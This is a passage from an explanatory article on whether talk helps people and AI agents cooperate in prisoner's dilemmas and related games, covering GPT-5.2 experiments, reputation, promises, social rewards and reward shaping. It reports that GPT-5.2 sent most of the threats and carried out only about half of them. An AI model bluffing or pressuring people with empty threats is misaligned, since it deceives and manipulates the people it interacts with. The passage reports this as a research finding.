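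The higher rate of cooperation with the AI is also uncertain. The 8.4-point gap was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. People who talked to the AI before every round were in Lancaster and had two minutes per conversation, while those who talked to each other were in Birmingham and had 40 seconds. The group that played with the AI without talking was also in Birmingham, although a difference between universities is unlikely to explain a gain of 35 points. Anwar and Georgalos had no pairs of people who played in silence, so they cannot tell whether talking helps more with a person or with an AI.

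### Who made the promises and threats

According to Anwar and Georgalos, participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats. These figures combine messages from people and from GPT-5.2, but the model made nearly all the threats, so the finding that threats were often empty applies mainly to GPT-5.2. When the model could talk before every round, 64 per cent of its messages threatened to punish defection, compared with 2 per cent of the messages people sent back. None of the 932 messages between people contained a threat.

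The promises behind the main figure were conditional, such as an offer to cooperate as long as the partner did. The speakers kept 94 to 98 per cent of them, but most of these promises also came from the model.

People sent each other much shorter messages, with a median of two words. They committed to a move in about 45 per cent of these messages. They cooperated after 85 per cent of the messages with a commitment and 78 per cent of those without one, a difference that was not statistically reliable. A promise therefore did little to distinguish the people who cooperated from those who didn't.

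### What the human mechanisms would require

Earlier experiments on people support four mechanisms by which communication helps people cooperate: planning, recognising cooperators, promise-keeping and social pressure. A standard reward-maximising agent learns only from its own payoff in the game and starts without most of what these mechanisms require.

Agents need a shared code to plan together. A standard learner begins with symbols that mean nothing, while S# comes with a set of phrases and language models have learned from human writing. Dizaji's rule corrected the agents' letters, and Eccles and colleagues rewarded agents for signalling and listening. The listener must also act on the messages. An early version of S# was limited because it could speak but not respond to what its partner said. A simple code may also be too vague to settle details. In longer games, S# could only make general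 suggestions, such as cooperating, and its partner had to work out how, whereas people in the token game could agree on who would harvest where and when.

To recognise cooperators, agents need lasting identities and a memory of what each one did. Many learning agents have some memory within an episode, and designers can easily give them different colours to identify them. Reputations that last beyond one episode are rarer. McKee and colleagues trained agents in groups of five, chosen at random from 120 for each episode, and reset every agent's record to zero each time. Wu's gossiping agents instead had shared opinions of one another, which the program maintained.

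For recognition to help, some agents must also cooperate. If every agent has learned to defect, even an agent with perfect memory will find only defectors. In the AI-Economist, all the agents share one network, so they differ in their circumstances but not in their policy.

A learning agent has a reason to keep a promise only if breaking it lowers its reward. Under a standard reward function, that happens only when others retaliate. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues added a penalty for lying to the reward, while Crandall and colleagues avoided the problem by deriving S#'s messages from its plans.

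A cost of lying does not resolve a dilemma if agents can decline to promise. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 8 points each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 12 and 0 if only one player defects. Suppose that defecting after a promise to cooperate costs 5 points. A player who has promised now does better by cooperating, since 8 is more than 12 − 5 and 0 is more than 4 − 5. But a player who has not promised still does better by defecting. The payoffs from deciding whether to promise are then:

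| | B promises | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A promises** | 8, 8 | 0, 12 |
| **A stays silent** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

This is the original dilemma again. The players can escape it if each promises to cooperate on the condition that the other makes the same promise. A player who makes this promise gets 8 if the other does too, and otherwise is free to defect and gets 4. A player who stays silent always gets 4. People can easily make such a promise in conversation, but an agent with a few arbitrary symbols would first have to learn how to express the condition.

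Social pressure works only on an agent that gains from approval or loses from disapproval. For a standard learner, a scolding is another observation that matters only if it predicts something that affects the agent's payoff, such as a fine. People appear to care directly about what others think of them. McKee and colleagues asked participants how much they worried about what others thought of their cleaning. On a seven-point scale, the answers averaged 4.0 for the identifiable episodes and 1.8 for the anonymous ones.

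McKee and colleagues built a similar concern into their agents, as Wu did with reputation. Jaques and colleagues instead reward an agent for influencing others, even if the others dislike the result. A shared language does not guarantee social pressure either. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), groups of five prompted agents played Port of Mars, a game about maintaining a shared settlement. The groups survived 81 per cent of the time when they could hold meetings and 71 per cent when they could not. In the meetings, the agents mostly discussed trade and spending on the settlement, and rarely brought up one another's harmful moves.

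### Whether a social reward builds in the answer

One can object that agents with an added social reward cooperate because their designers designed them to. Hughes and colleagues partly concede this, noting that researchers often choose such rewards by hand to get agents to solve a particular task. Mathematically, this is the same as shaping, or adding rewards to steer training towards a desired behaviour. In the Cleanup study, the designers chose cleaning as the behaviour to compare, penalised agents for lagging behind, and weakened the comparison in the anonymous version, so it is not surprising that the agents cleaned less when anonymous.

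The case for these rewards is that pure selfishness is also an assumption, and a poor one for people. In He and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the participants cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma after meeting their partner in silence. A model of people should include the motives that people have, which is why economists have long added a dislike of inequality to their models. The reward in Cleanup also does not specify how much the group should clean or in what order, so the agents had to learn both.

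Hughes and colleagues add that most other rewards used in Cleanup would not predict any effect of anonymity, because those rewards depend on how many apples each agent gets, not on who the agents are. But their own reward does not depend on identities either, only on the group's average. Anonymity affects it because it uses information about cleaning, which the anonymous version distorts.

The objection matters less if the aim is to explain human behaviour, because a social reward is then a legitimate hypothesis, to be judged by how well it fits. So far the fit is loose, since anonymity affected the agents' returns about three times as much as the people's. If the aim is to find out whether talk can get selfish agents out of a dilemma, the reward changes the problem, because an agent that loses points for lagging behind no longer has the same incentive to defect.

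McKee and colleagues tested their agents only in the game Cleanup, without a chat channel. A stricter test would set the strength of the agents' social reward from people's behaviour in one game, then use the same agents to predict how people respond to a chat channel in another game.
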